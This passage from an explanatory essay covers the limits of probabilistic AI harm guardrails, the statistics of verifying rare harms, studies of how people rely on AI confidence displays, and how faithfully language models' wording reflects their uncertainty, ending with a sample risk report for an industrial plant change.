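So far, the proposal is mostly theory. The 2026 paper reports no trained predictor and no experiments, and it gives requirements for separating claims from facts but no finished algorithm. The 2024 paper includes an experiment on its harm bounds, but it ends with open problems that must be solved before the theorems can lead to a practical guardrail. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, calls the work a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee, and says the team proposes experiments to test those assumptions.

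### Why rare harms are hardest to verify

Even a finished guardrail would be hard to check against outcomes. If 3,000 independent trials produce no harm, they support only an upper bound of about 0.1% on the probability of harm per trial, because at that probability 3,000 trials would still produce no harm about 5% of the time. By the same standard, supporting a claim of one in a million would take about three million trials without harm.

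Rewording existing scenarios can add much less information than writing new ones. If an evaluator writes 100 scenarios and rewords each one 30 times, her 3,000 trials may give her little more information than 100 would, in which case the upper bound would be about 3%.

The engineer might want to know whether changes rated at a 0.7% risk of shutdown actually have a 1.2% risk. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, she would need the outcomes of about 2,100 such changes, which would shut the plant down 15 to 25 times. With the margin in place, the system withholds all such changes, so she would never see their outcomes.

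One way round this is to break a rare harm into more common steps. Suppose a change sets the wrong pressure 1% of the time, the alarm fails 5% of the time, and the operator misses the problem 2% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives a 0.001% probability of harm. Each step is common enough to test with hundreds or thousands of cases. But she has to measure the later steps under the conditions that the earlier failures create. If the operator relies entirely on the alarm, he misses every problem when it fails, and the real risk is 0.05%, or 50 times as high.

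### What people do with stated confidence

A sound probability can still lead to a bad decision if the reader ignores it or trusts it too much. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 272 American adults. In each case, participants read a table of facts about a person in California, such as age, job and education, and judged whether that person earned more than $80,000. They did ten practice cases and then 40 for a bonus, and learned after each answer whether it was right.

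Four groups had help from a program that was right in 32 of the 40 cases. The researchers chose its eight errors so that half came with low confidence and half with high.

| What participants saw | Average share right |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's answer | 79.0% |
| Its answer and its overall accuracy of 80% | 79.6% |
| Its answer and its confidence in that answer | 82.5% |
| Its answer, its overall accuracy and its accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

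Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. Copying the program every time would have scored 80%, and even the best group got just one more case in 40 right than that.

The two successful displays helped when they were informative, but otherwise they made participants more likely to follow wrong answers. Compared with showing the answer alone, showing confidence cut the odds that participants followed a wrong, low-confidence answer by about 40%. But it multiplied the odds that they followed a wrong, high-confidence answer by 2.8, which in the fitted model raises the probability for a typical participant from about 84% to 94%. Showing accuracy on similar people multiplied the same odds by 1.9, and the difference between the two displays was not statistically significant.

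*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) bases its recommendations for doctors on a 272-participant study, apparently the same one. It says that showing the AI's accuracy on similar cases was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The 2025 measurements don't support this, since showing that accuracy made people more likely to follow confident wrong answers, though perhaps less so than showing the AI's confidence did. The participants were also members of the public guessing incomes, so the study is weak evidence about clinical decisions.

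Other experiments also found that the benefit is modest. *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023) found that seeing an AI's prediction clearly improved people's accuracy, and that also seeing its uncertainty improved accuracy a little more (p = 0.049). In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when participants saw the AI's answer. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so most would have done better to copy it. People who felt sure beforehand were less likely to switch. Explanations of the AI's answer did not improve accuracy further, although participants' confidence had risen.

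### Matching a model's words to its confidence

Language models usually express uncertainty in words, or leave it out. In 2024, Yona, Aharoni and Geva proposed a test that compares how decisive an answer sounds with how consistently the model gives it. If a model gives 1932 as the year a bridge opened in six samples out of ten but writes "The bridge opened in 1932", the wording implies a confidence of 1 and the samples imply 0.6, a gap of 0.4. They found that models mostly answered decisively even when their samples disagreed. Prompts that asked for hedging produced more hedges, but the hedges matched the models' internal uncertainty poorly. The models tested are now old, so the test is more useful than the results.

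Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that people overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers when they read the models' default explanations, and that longer explanations raised their confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. People in the study judged accuracy better when the wording of the explanations reflected the model's internal confidence.

Wording can faithfully reflect a model's confidence even when that confidence is poorly calibrated. For example, a model that outputs the same wrong year in every sample and labels it certain passes the faithfulness test perfectly. A system should therefore recalibrate its confidence before choosing the words, and print the number as well, because readers differ in what they take "likely" to mean.

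### What to put in the report

A report on the change at the plant might read as follows.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Event | An unplanned shutdown of more than one hour within 30 days of the change |
| Source of the probability | The posterior of the plant's failure model, which gives 0.7% |
| Approximations | 1,100 nearly independent MCMC draws, with no simplification of the posterior |
| Tests | Rank tests on 1,000 simulated datasets, including ranks of the likelihood, found no fault. In 400 past changes with an average forecast of 0.7%, there were 2 shutdowns, against 2.8 expected |
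| Data covered | Two makes of pump at pressures up to 8 bar. The change sets 7 bar |
| Remaining error | About 0.5 points either way from sampling. This excludes errors in the failure model |

The 2 shutdowns in 400 past changes are compatible with any rate from about 0.06% to 1.8%, so the record can't show whether the risk is above 1%, even though it looks reassuring. The report should give that range next to the count. If the change had set the pressure to 10 bar, the manager could see from the report's entry on the data covered that neither the sampling error nor the past record applies.

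The report should give the 0.7% and the 0.5 points separately, not just their sum of 1.2%. A manager with a limit of 2% can then see that the change passes easily, and one with a limit of 1% can see that a few thousand more draws might reduce the margin enough for it to pass. If the report gave only "1.2%", a later user might add her own margin and count the same error twice.
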